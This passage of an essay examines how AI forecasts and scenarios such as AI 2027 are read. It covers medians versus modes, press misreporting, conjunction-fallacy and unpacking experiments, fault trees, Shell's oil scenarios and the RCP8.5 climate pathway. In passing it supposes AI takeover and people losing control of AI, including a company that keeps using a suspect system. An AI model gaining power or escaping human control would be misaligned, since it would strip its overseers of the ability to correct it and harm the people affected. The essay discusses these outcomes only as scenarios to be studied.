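Some rows in the table are not comparable, even where the milestone is the same. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if developers went as fast as technically feasible. It admits that it was unclear about this before, and that some members had assumed no slowdown while its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for one. If governments or companies slow AI down, the milestones should therefore arrive later than in the table's most recent forecasts.

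A single median also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range for the Automated Coder as well.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

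The three nearly agree about how soon the milestone might arrive, since their 10% dates are only five months apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. All three could therefore take a story set in 2027 seriously while disagreeing about how likely a long wait is. Lifland's range also shows why a mode tends to come before a median, because his 10% date is two and a half years before his median and his 90% date is more than forty years after it.

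### Did the title mislead?

Critics of the title argued that a year between the authors' medians, such as 2029 or 2030, would have represented the team's views better. They also worried that if 2027 passed quietly, many people would conclude that the authors had been wrong and ignore the rest of the warning, even though it would apply just as well to an AI built in 2030.

The authors replied that they had never been confident about 2027 and had said so several times in the scenario. They later added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword. Alexander wrote at publication that 2027 was too likely to rule out safely, and that a concrete story would be useful even if events moved more slowly. A danger can deserve a warning even when its probability is well below 50%, just as people insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen.

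Both sides have a point. The authors described their uncertainty accurately in the foreword, but far more people see a title than read a foreword, and a title consisting of a year looks like a prediction for that year. They could have kept the same story and warning under a title without a date.

The misunderstanding became public in January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model. *The Guardian* announced that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, and several other outlets ran similar articles. The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors:

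- *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the group had been confident that an AI milestone would arrive in 2027.
- *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with a result from the new model that was not a mode.
- The same four treated the dates displayed on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when they came from Lifland's estimates.

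The first complaint may be a little harsh on *The Guardian*. Its article did describe 2027 as a "most likely" estimate and mention that other team members expected later dates, according to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. But the article then set 2027 beside a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, which suggests a seven-year delay. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

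The group accepted some of the blame, conceding that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A journalist who wanted to compare medians with medians or modes with modes would have had to search for the numbers. The group also changed the website to show dates based on Kokotajlo's estimates.

### Median inputs do not always give a median result

The dates on the website came from running the model once, with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project warns that these dates can differ significantly from the model's median forecast. To get the median forecast, a forecaster has to simulate many futures with different inputs, as the UN's demographers do, and find the date by which half of those futures have reached the milestone.

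Setting each of the five steps above to its median gives a total of five years, but the median total is about seven, so a scenario built from the medians is not a central forecast. The five-year total is correct only if no step takes unusually long. In most futures at least one does, and the model's median total includes those delays.

Sometimes the difference is small. The August update includes a calculation based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the uplift was 2, and he thought an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. He also estimated that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. For the excess to grow from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

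If only the doubling time were uncertain, May 2028 would also be the median result. Doubling times shorter than five months would always give earlier dates and longer ones would always give later dates, so half the runs would fall on each side. The median can differ from May 2028 when several inputs are uncertain at once, especially if delays can be much longer than time savings.

A forecaster may also disagree with his own model. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might contain mistakes or leave out something important. He now thinks his date looks more accurate than the model's. In January 2026, he put the Automated Coder a year and a half later than the new model's date. He put AGI a year and a half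 earlier than the model's date, because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design and the wider economy.

### Back to 2027

In November 2026 the forecasts changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

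All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. The group also ran several simple extrapolations alongside its main model, and these give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of them gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about the inputs, so the distinction that confused the press in January changes the date by only two months here.

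The year in the title is thus a central forecast again, but for a milestone in AI research. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some of them still have a median later than 2027. Even a correct date would not make the rest of the story likely, since a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 without any of the story's other events.

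In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when the decisive events come later. This advice holds whether the better estimate is 45% or 55%, even though the median date would fall after the end of 2027 in the first case and before it in the second.

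### The middle story of a set

Readers can also mistake a scenario for a central forecast because it sits between two others, as Shell's managers did with the middle one of three. The mistake is understandable, since the medium variant in official population projections usually is the central forecast, between a high and a low one. Three AI scenarios called "slow", "steady" and "fast" look similar, so readers may take "steady" as the forecast.

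The middle of a scenario set depends on which stories the writers included. If they add two more stories about very fast progress, the old "fast" story becomes the middle one, although nothing in the world has changed. In the UK government's 2023 set, for example, the middle capability score among the five scenarios was 4 out of 5. In its 2026 set, it was 3. A reader who took the middle for a forecast would think the government had lowered its expectations for AI, although even the lowest-scoring scenario in the new set assumes substantial progress.

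The middle scenario can even be the least likely one. Suppose a reader gives a 45% chance to slow progress, 20% to steady progress and 35% to a take-off. Her median is steady progress, because slower and faster progress each have less than a 50% chance, even though she thinks each of them is more likely than steady progress.

A story that is average in every respect is also unlikely. If five independent factors each have a one-in-five chance of falling in the middle fifth of their range, the chance that all five do is 1 in 3,125. Many futures that are middling overall will combine something very good with something very bad. One might have excellent medicine and mass unemployment, for instance, and a reader who had pictured steady, moderate change would hardly recognise it as the middle case.

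### When the median falls between two peaks

A chart of income per person could show three lines continuing from today. The middle line rises by 2% a year, as incomes have often done in rich countries. Another shoots upwards because superintelligent AI has transformed the economy, and the last drops to zero because humanity has died out. The middle line looks like the forecast, and the other two look like remote possibilities.

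However, the lines don't show how likely each scenario is. One economist might give ordinary growth a 98% probability and each extreme 1%, while another might give ordinary growth 10% and each extreme 45%. The middle line is the median for both, even though the second economist thinks ordinary growth is very unlikely.

An average would not help the second economist much. After 25 years of growth at 2%, income would be about 1.6 times today's. If it were a hundred times today's in the best case and zero in the worst, her average would be about 45 times today's, which is far from all three futures.

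A forecast of when AGI will arrive can also have two peaks. A forecaster may think that either current methods will produce AGI soon or it will require a discovery that could take decades. Suppose she gives 45% to the years before 2030, spreads 10% evenly over the twenty years from 2030 to 2049, and gives 45% to 2050 or later. Her median is the start of 2040, but she gives AGI only a 0.5% chance of arriving that year.

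A government that followed her advice and prepared for 2040 would have a 45% chance of being at least ten years late. She would help it more by giving the two likely periods and the chance of each.

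## How stories change what people think is likely

In experiments, students, doctors and professional forecasters have all shown the conjunction fallacy, judging a story more likely because it had more detail. Readers may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a possible future because it seems strange, though the evidence for that is much less direct. So the same person could find one AI scenario too convincing and another too absurd, for reasons that have little to do with how likely either is.

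### Adding a cause

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations.

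The forecasters who read the longer version gave it more than three times the probability that the others gave the shorter one, although the longer version can't be more probable. The effect was in the same direction but smaller for a second question to the forecasters and a similar one to Canadian students.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged it | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
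| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone asked about a large fall in consumption already thinks of higher prices. Naming a cause raises estimates of likelihood more when readers would not have thought of it themselves.

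They also suggest that a cause has this effect because it is easier to judge whether an invasion would lead to a suspension than to judge how likely both events are. Someone who imagines the invasion concludes that relations would probably break down, and this high conditional probability raises their estimate for the whole story. The reader focuses too much on the probability of a suspension given an invasion, and too little on the probability of the invasion itself.

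Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told students about Mr P., a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and asked them to rank possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the killing was "to prevent him from talking to the police", even though that version excludes killings for any other reason. In several such problems, a motive raised the estimate most when it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely on its own and did not come to mind immediately.

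AI scenarios supply many causes of this kind. A bare claim that people will lose control of AI by 2030 may sound remote, but it sounds less remote in a story where a company keeps using a suspect system because China is two months behind. This is an inference from the older experiments, none of which used AI scenarios.

The forecasters in Istanbul may have been less irrational than they look. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Someone who had not thought of Poland could reasonably raise their estimate of a suspension after reading the question that mentioned it. If so, the lower estimate was partly at fault, because the first group had overlooked an important way for relations to break down. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1%, then reads a takeover story and gives it 5%, has to change one of the two numbers, but the experiment doesn't show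 which.

### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people would break the rule when comparing the two statements directly. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

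People seemed to judge probability by resemblance. Most students who ranked the statements by resemblance said Linda was more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called her just a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

They tried several ways of making the rule more obvious:

- They changed the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of 75 students, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable.
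- They asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the feminist bank teller.
- They gave 58 students an argument for each answer. The argument from resemblance convinced 65% of them, although the other argument explained the rule correctly.

Education reduced the error in only some versions of the problem. When doctoral students in decision science ranked the two statements among eight, 85% made the error. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements on a scale, 36% did. Physicians also did badly when judging medical cases. Tversky and Kahneman gave practising physicians descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. For a woman with a blood clot in her lung, the list included partial paralysis, which would be unusual, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath. Across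 five such problems, physicians ranked the pair of symptoms above the less likely symptom alone 91% of the time on average.

An AI researcher reading a scenario may therefore be no safer from this error than anyone else. Her expertise should help her notice technical mistakes, but a story without any may fit her picture of the field very well, and the same kind of fit misled the physicians.

### "Probable" or "plausible"?

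A well-known objection is that the participants were answering a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) point out in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that "probable" has several everyday meanings. Linda's description is irrelevant to a purely mathematical answer, but participants could reasonably assume that it mattered and that they were being asked which statement fitted it better.

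Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain "probability" to someone who spoke little German. Fifteen had broken the rule, but only 7 of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical. When the students chose meanings from a list, the most common were possibility, conceivability, plausibility and reasonableness. Another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, how many were feminists and how many were both, and none of these students broke the rule.

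This objection matters for scenarios because planners ask people to judge plausibility. Someone who calls AI 2027 "quite likely" may only mean that its events fit together. She makes a mistake about probability only if she uses that judgement to decide, say, how much money to spend on preventing a takeover.

Asking for numbers of people does not always remove the effect. Kahneman and Hertwig tested their competing predictions together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001), they asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. They also tried a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout who went to Asia to learn crafts. The results varied between experiments, but Kahneman's prediction did better with Linda than with James.

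Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, registered their plans before repeating the test online with 1,032 people. Each person saw only one description of each character.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely description alone | 9.9 bank tellers | 18.4 Republicans |
| Joined by "and" | 18.8 bank tellers and feminists | 15.2 Republicans and artists |
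| Joined by "and are" | 19.6 bank tellers and are feminists | 15.6 Republicans and are artists |

"Bank tellers and feminists" could mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, so the third row uses a clearer wording, which made hardly any difference. Linda's figure still roughly doubled when people read the longer description, even though nobody had used the word "probable", but James's figure fell slightly. A detail that suits a character therefore doesn't always raise the estimate, and adding details to an AI scenario may not always make it seem more likely.

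The people online and the students in Munich also saw different versions of the question. The students estimated all three numbers, so they could notice that the feminist bank tellers were also bank tellers. The people online each saw only one description, so they had nothing to compare it with. Scenario readers are usually in the same position, because they see the detailed story but no separate question about the wider outcome.

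People also make this error in gambles, where ordinary language matters less. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green added at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of the 125 students who played for real money preferred the longer one, probably because it had a larger share of green.

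*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) compared errors of both kinds. In a typical chip game, a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag with two blue chips and eight red ones. A team of two wins only if both players draw blue, one from a bag with the same mix and the other from a bag with eight blue chips and two red ones. The single player has a 20% chance of winning and the team has a 16% chance. Some adults still choose the team, although they can see the numbers.

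In three preregistered studies, Marshall and Meins found that adults who made more errors about chips also tended to make more errors about people. In the last study, with 76 adults, thinking aloud reduced the errors about people but not those about chips. Misunderstood words can't easily explain the errors about chips, so Hertwig and Gigerenzer's objection probably accounts for only part of the Linda effect.

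### Splitting an outcome into stories

An author can also make an outcome seem more likely by listing several ways it could happen. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by assuming that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually give the longer description a higher probability.

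In support theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judgements for A and B add up to 100%. But when someone divides A into separate possibilities, their combined support is usually greater than the support for A as a whole. Psychologists call this division unpacking.

For example, a reader might give a support of 3 to "AI progress stalls" and 7 to "AI progress continues", so the judged probability of a stall is 30%. If a writer describes the stall as a chip shortage, an investor panic, a lack of training data or some other obstacle, its support might rise to 5 and its judged probability to 5/12, or about 42%, even though the list contains no new evidence about AI. If the writer instead listed several ways for progress to continue, again without new evidence, and raised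 the support for that side from 7 to 12, the judged probability of a stall would fall to 20%.

Doctors respond to unpacking too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, and the average answers were:

- He dies in hospital: 14%.
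- He leaves hospital but dies within a year: 26%.
- He lives for more than one year but less than ten: 55%.
- He lives for more than ten years: 69%.

The average estimates add up to 164%, although only one of these outcomes can happen. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so people do not simply overestimate whatever they are asked about. The total becomes too high when there are several specific possibilities and each person compares one of them with a vague remainder.

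A reader who judges ten mutually exclusive AI endings one at a time could make the same mistake and give them probabilities that add up to well over 100%. The simplest check is to add up the numbers. But the total doesn't show which estimates are too high, and scaling all ten down proportionally to total 100% would leave no room for futures outside the set.

People sometimes base their probabilities on how many possibilities are listed. In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a woman with abdominal pain. One group estimated probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other group's list had three more diagnoses. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one, close to the third and the sixth that an even split would give each entry. The doctors weren't only splitting evenly, though,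 because "none of the above" received 50% on the short list.

*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* uses the term "ignorance prior" for the habit of giving each possibility an equal chance. A reader with no view on AI who did this with the UK government's five 2026 scenarios would give each one 20%, which adds up to 40% for slow progress, 40% for continued progress and 20% for a take-off. If the government had written one slow scenario and two take-offs, the same reader would have given a take-off 40% without learning anything about how likely it is.

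Unpacking can affect decisions as well as probability estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students whether to order a brain scan for a woman with a headache and fever. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other possibilities. The longer list may have reminded students of dangers they should have considered, so recommending more scans wasn't necessarily worse. Listing several routes to an AI disaster could have the same benefit, as long as readers don't take the length of the list as evidence that a disaster is likely.

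### Possibilities missing from the list

People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this with fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree showed why a car might not start, with branches including a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw one with several major branches removed.

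If the missing branches account for many breakdowns, people who see the shorter tree should give much more weight to "all other problems". The participants hardly allowed for the missing branches. *Fault Trees* reports this result for experienced garage mechanics as well as college students. The mechanics knew about the missing faults but did not take them fully into account.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch of the tree more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Adding more detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Two stories about a stall may therefore influence readers more than one story with ten extra pages. This is an inference from a diagram of car faults, which lacks the causes and motives that make a story persuasive.

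In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people neglect the missing branches. The missing causes might not come to mind (availability), people might be unsure what "all other problems" includes (ambiguity), or they might trust the tree to cover the important causes (credibility). *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust fully.

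All three explanations could apply to AI scenarios. A reader of the UK government's 2023 scenarios may forget that a largely benign future is possible, or wrongly assume that the government left it out because it was unlikely. A warning that the scenarios do not cover every future may not prevent this, because the mechanics saw a branch labelled "all other problems" and still gave it too little weight.

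### Writing scenarios instead of reading them

Tversky and Kahneman considered scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting limits on its probability. But they called it "highly misleading" to use scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

Stories can change what people think is likely through the conjunction fallacy, and also because a scenario suits an outcome with one clear path better than an outcome with many. A careful plan can succeed through a series of likely steps, which a writer can describe in order, but it can fail in dozens of ways, each of them unlikely. Even if success and failure are equally probable, success makes a better story. Plan A has this advantage because it follows one route from a treaty to safe AI, and no single story can include all the ways the treaty might collapse.

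People who write several scenarios may benefit more than people who read one. The research project that identified the superforecasters trained participants in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, for less than an hour a year over four years. According to *Better forecasting*, the scenario training covered assumptions, the forces driving events, and best and worst cases. It also taught participants that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, which addresses the mistake the physicians in Tel Aviv made.

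*Better forecasting* calls the training a rare exception, because there is otherwise little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions. This finding covers the training as a whole, so it does not show how much the scenario part contributed or whether reading a published scenario helps. Dividing 100% among four invented futures makes a forecaster notice that they compete, but a reader of one long story can give it a high probability without lowering that of any other.

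### When a strange future seems impossible

The experiments above did not test the common claim that people dismiss AI scenarios because they sound like science fiction, but they do show that some details make a combination seem less likely. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, the students who read about Linda also read about Bill, an unimaginative accountant type. People judged it less probable that Bill was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby than that either was true alone. The two details contradicted each other, so together they did not sound like a real person.

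The same habit of judging by resemblance could therefore make people too ready to believe one scenario and too ready to reject another. Tversky and Kahneman give the world economy as an example of a system that people may have a mental model of and compare possible outcomes with. A reader whose model comes from the past thirty years would find Plan A's economy, which roughly doubles every year, a very poor match. She might then reject the scenario without considering whether AI workers could cause such growth. She could still be right that the scenario is unlikely, but a poor match with the past can't show that, because the scenario describes a change in how the economy works.

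Some forecasters in the Istanbul experiment may also have dismissed a future they could not picture. Those who read only about a suspension of relations gave it a probability of 0.14%, perhaps because they could not think of what might cause it. If so, adding Poland to the scenario partly corrected an underestimate. A detailed scenario could do the same for a reader who has never thought about how AI might gain power. But it could also lead her to overestimate the probability, and the experiment cannot measure either error because the correct probability is unknown.

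Resemblance to fiction could also make a scenario seem either more or less likely. Anyone who has seen films about hostile robots can easily imagine an AI takeover, and people tend to think that what comes to mind easily is common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked others how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. The typical estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Familiar films might make a takeover seem more likely in the same way.

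But the films could also give readers a reason to dismiss the whole subject as fantasy. This reaction can be reasonable, because novelists choose events for their drama, and a very dramatic scenario raises the suspicion that its author did the same. That is a reason to check how the author chose the events, but it is little evidence about whether a particular event could happen. Amodei avoided "sci-fi baggage" in his hopeful essay, which suggests that he expected some readers to react badly to it, but doesn't show that they would have.

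The experiments suggest, but do not prove, that detail should raise a reader's estimate when it gives a believable cause she had not considered, and when she sees the story without the more general outcome to compare it with. Detail should lower her estimate when it contradicts what she believes about people, technology or politics. A company hiding a safety problem for commercial reasons is familiar, so it may make a bleak scenario more convincing. Two rival governments giving up a military advantage for the common good is less familiar, so each further detail of their cooperation could make a hopeful scenario sound more naive. An arms-control negotiator who has seen rivals agree before might find the same details convincing.

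Researchers could test this fairly easily with AI scenarios. They could ask participants how likely an outcome such as an AI takeover is, then randomly assign each person a story in which it has a familiar cause, a strange cause, or the same strange cause written like a film plot. Afterwards, participants would estimate the probability of both the story and the outcome. If the familiar cause raised the estimates and the strange one lowered them, a likely explanation would be how well each story fit people's existing beliefs. If the film version lowered them further while describing the same events, readers would be reacting to its resemblance to fiction.

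## How past scenarios compare with what happened

Some of the years that older scenarios describe have now passed, so we can roughly check those scenarios against what happened, which experiments on readers cannot do. A few contain impressive correct predictions, but most of these look more ordinary once we count the misses and consider what other people were predicting at the time.

### What could count as a test

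A forecaster who gives probabilities is easy to score. If she gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. A set of scenarios without probabilities can't fail this test, because its writers never said how likely each scenario was.

A set of scenarios can fail by being too narrow. If events leave its range within a few years, the planners probably underestimated their uncertainty. If events stay inside the range, that is weaker evidence that the planners judged their uncertainty well, since they can guarantee this result by making the range enormous.

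Some scenarios also contain claims with dates, which a grader can mark right or wrong. The share that came true means little unless the grader knows how hard the claims were to get right. For example, a writer who predicts only that computers will get faster will be right every time without telling readers anything useful.

Planners usually care more about whether a scenario improves decisions than whether it comes true. A company that prepares for a shortage may benefit even if the shortage arrives late or for a different reason. But showing that a scenario improved a decision requires knowing what the company would have done without it, and companies rarely test that.

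### Shell and the oil shock

Shell's reputation for foresight comes mainly from the autumn of 1973, when oil-producing countries cut production and raised prices, and the price of oil quadrupled. In a booklet about forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) says the 1973 scenarios brought gains "running into the billions of dollars", because the company sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) says the company's first global scenarios anticipated the shock. When it was published, Cornelius was Shell's chief economist and Romani also worked there.

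The original planning documents are less impressive, according to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports that a Shell study from January 1971 included no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 or $3.50 by 1985. The highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis".

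*The man who saw the future*, an article in the business magazine *strategy+business*, puts the real price of oil in 1975 at $13, more than twice the top of Shell's range. It also says that during 1972 and early 1973 the planners warned of a price as high as $10. They may have said so in conversation, but Jefferson's lower figure comes from the scenario book itself. Jefferson records that he made a better guess himself before he joined Shell, when he told its chairman that oil would cost $10 to $12 after 1976.

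The planners predicted the kind of event better than its size. Three of the January 1973 scenarios included sudden changes in the price and availability of oil before 1980. Pierre Wack, who led the work with Ted Newland, had warned senior managers of a "major discontinuity" in September 1972. In *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, Turnbull (2022) reports from the archives that Wack expected the supply gap around 1975. In October 1973 Wack and his colleagues were still visiting governments to persuade them that a crisis was likely, and the embargo began later that month.

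Shell was also not the only oil company to expect supply problems. Turnbull notes that others warned governments about shortages. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the scenarios by Jenny Andersson, describes a study in which BP foresaw that OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, would restrict supply. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both used to work for Shell and interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team, say they have "no solid examples" of the company anticipating events better than its competitors.

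The scenarios could still have helped Shell if its managers took the warning more seriously than other managers did. Historians disagree about whether the scenarios influenced Shell. Fosbrook doubts they had much effect on its strategy, while Turnbull concludes from Wack's papers that they influenced the company. Jefferson gives a small example of their influence from 1975, when Shell was considering a major expansion in chemicals. He used the scenario work to help persuade the planners that customers were only restocking and that demand had not really recovered.

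The scenarios' influence was not always helpful. One of the 1971 scenarios described a world that used far more coal and nuclear power. Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business from Gulf in 1973, then gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Jimmy Davidson, who had run Shell's planning, recalled that the team's work "resulted directly" in the company's coal and nuclear investments. Any estimate of what the scenarios earned for Shell would have to subtract these losses.

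### How the success became a legend

Early accounts by Shell's staff were fairly dry. Fosbrook describes two articles, from 1979 and 1980, that present scenarios as a way of thinking about uncertain oil supplies and do not mention Wack. The story of a visionary who saw the crisis coming spread about ten years later, largely through the business journalist Art Kleiner. He wrote an admiring article about Wack, ghostwrote books for two former Shell planners, and worked on a best-seller by the management writer Peter Senge that praised Shell's scenarios. Kleiner also wrote the *strategy+business* article. A reader who found the story in all these places might think that several independent sources agreed.

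Shell also had many chances to be right. Wilkinson and Kupers count 34 rounds of scenarios and updates between 1971 and 2013. Suppose each round had only two stories, and each story had an independent 2% chance of resembling some later event closely enough to become famous. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁸, or about 75%.

The 1977 set shows how easily people can remember the scenario that proved right and forget the others. In "Relapse", inflation rose sharply and conflict in the Middle East shook the world economy, which fits the second oil shock of 1979 quite well. But the same set included "Carter Miracle", in which US President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restored confidence.

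Cornelius and colleagues list some misses, including the rise of China and the new scale of global terrorism. They also describe what may be a better success than 1973. In a 1984 scenario called "Next Wave", the price of oil could fall to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987, and the oil market did collapse in 1986. The scenario included a specific price and date, although it was still one possibility among several.

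### A hundred innovations by 2000

Herman Kahn, whose work inspired Shell's planners, made predictions that were easier to grade. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and reported that fewer than half had arrived in time. If "very likely" means at least an 80% chance, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

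About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends, since computing kept getting cheaper and more powerful for decades and forecasters could extrapolate from that.

This is mildly encouraging for people who write AI scenarios, because they often rely on similar trends in computing power and benchmark scores. But they have no comparable trends for predicting the rest of their stories, such as how a president will respond to a leaked memo or how quickly hospitals will change the way they work.

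### The top of the climate range

Climate scientists can check their scenarios against much better measurements. Around 2010 they settled on four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heat that would be warming the Earth in 2100. In this pathway, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rise to about 42 billion tonnes in 2020 and more than 100 billion by 2100. Actual emissions were about 37 billion tonnes in 2019 and about 38 billion in 2025.

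Many researchers and journalists nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", and so used a high-end case as a central forecast. They did this partly because RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy and the other three pathways had lower emissions, so it looked like what would happen if governments did nothing. But it was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios that researchers had published at the time.

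In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the use of RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway, as a "business as usual" baseline. They pointed out that it needed a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and that under the policies of the time, warming of about 3°C by 2100 was more likely than the nearly 5°C often associated with the pathway. A study that compares a climate policy with RCP8.5 can therefore exaggerate what the policy achieves, because part of the improvement would have happened anyway.

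Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway's total. Emissions from clearing land had been higher than RCP8.5 assumed, which made up for lower emissions from fossil fuels. The early match is weak evidence that coal use will grow fivefold by 2100, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020.

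A better defence of high-end cases is that they help people manage risk. Designers of sea walls and nuclear power stations need to know what could happen if things go badly. Warming could also be severe even if emissions stay well below RCP8.5, because the climate could respond more strongly than expected, for instance if thawing ground releases more carbon. This defence justifies studying high-end cases, but not presenting them as the expected outcome.

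The scenarios for CMIP7, the current round of the international project that compares climate models, have a lower maximum for emissions than the old ones. Detlef van Vuuren and the other scientists who designed them consider the old high end implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly. They also found many of the old low pathways implausible, because emissions did not fall in the 2020s as those pathways required. Scientists could learn this only from measurements taken after the old scenarios were written.

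The high end may still have been reasonable in 2010, when coal use had been growing fast and solar power was still expensive. Warnings based on the high scenarios may also have encouraged some of the policies that made those scenarios less likely. A bleak AI scenario could likewise prove wrong because warnings based on it helped prevent it, and that would be hard to tell from an ordinary forecasting mistake.

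### "What 2026 Looks Like"

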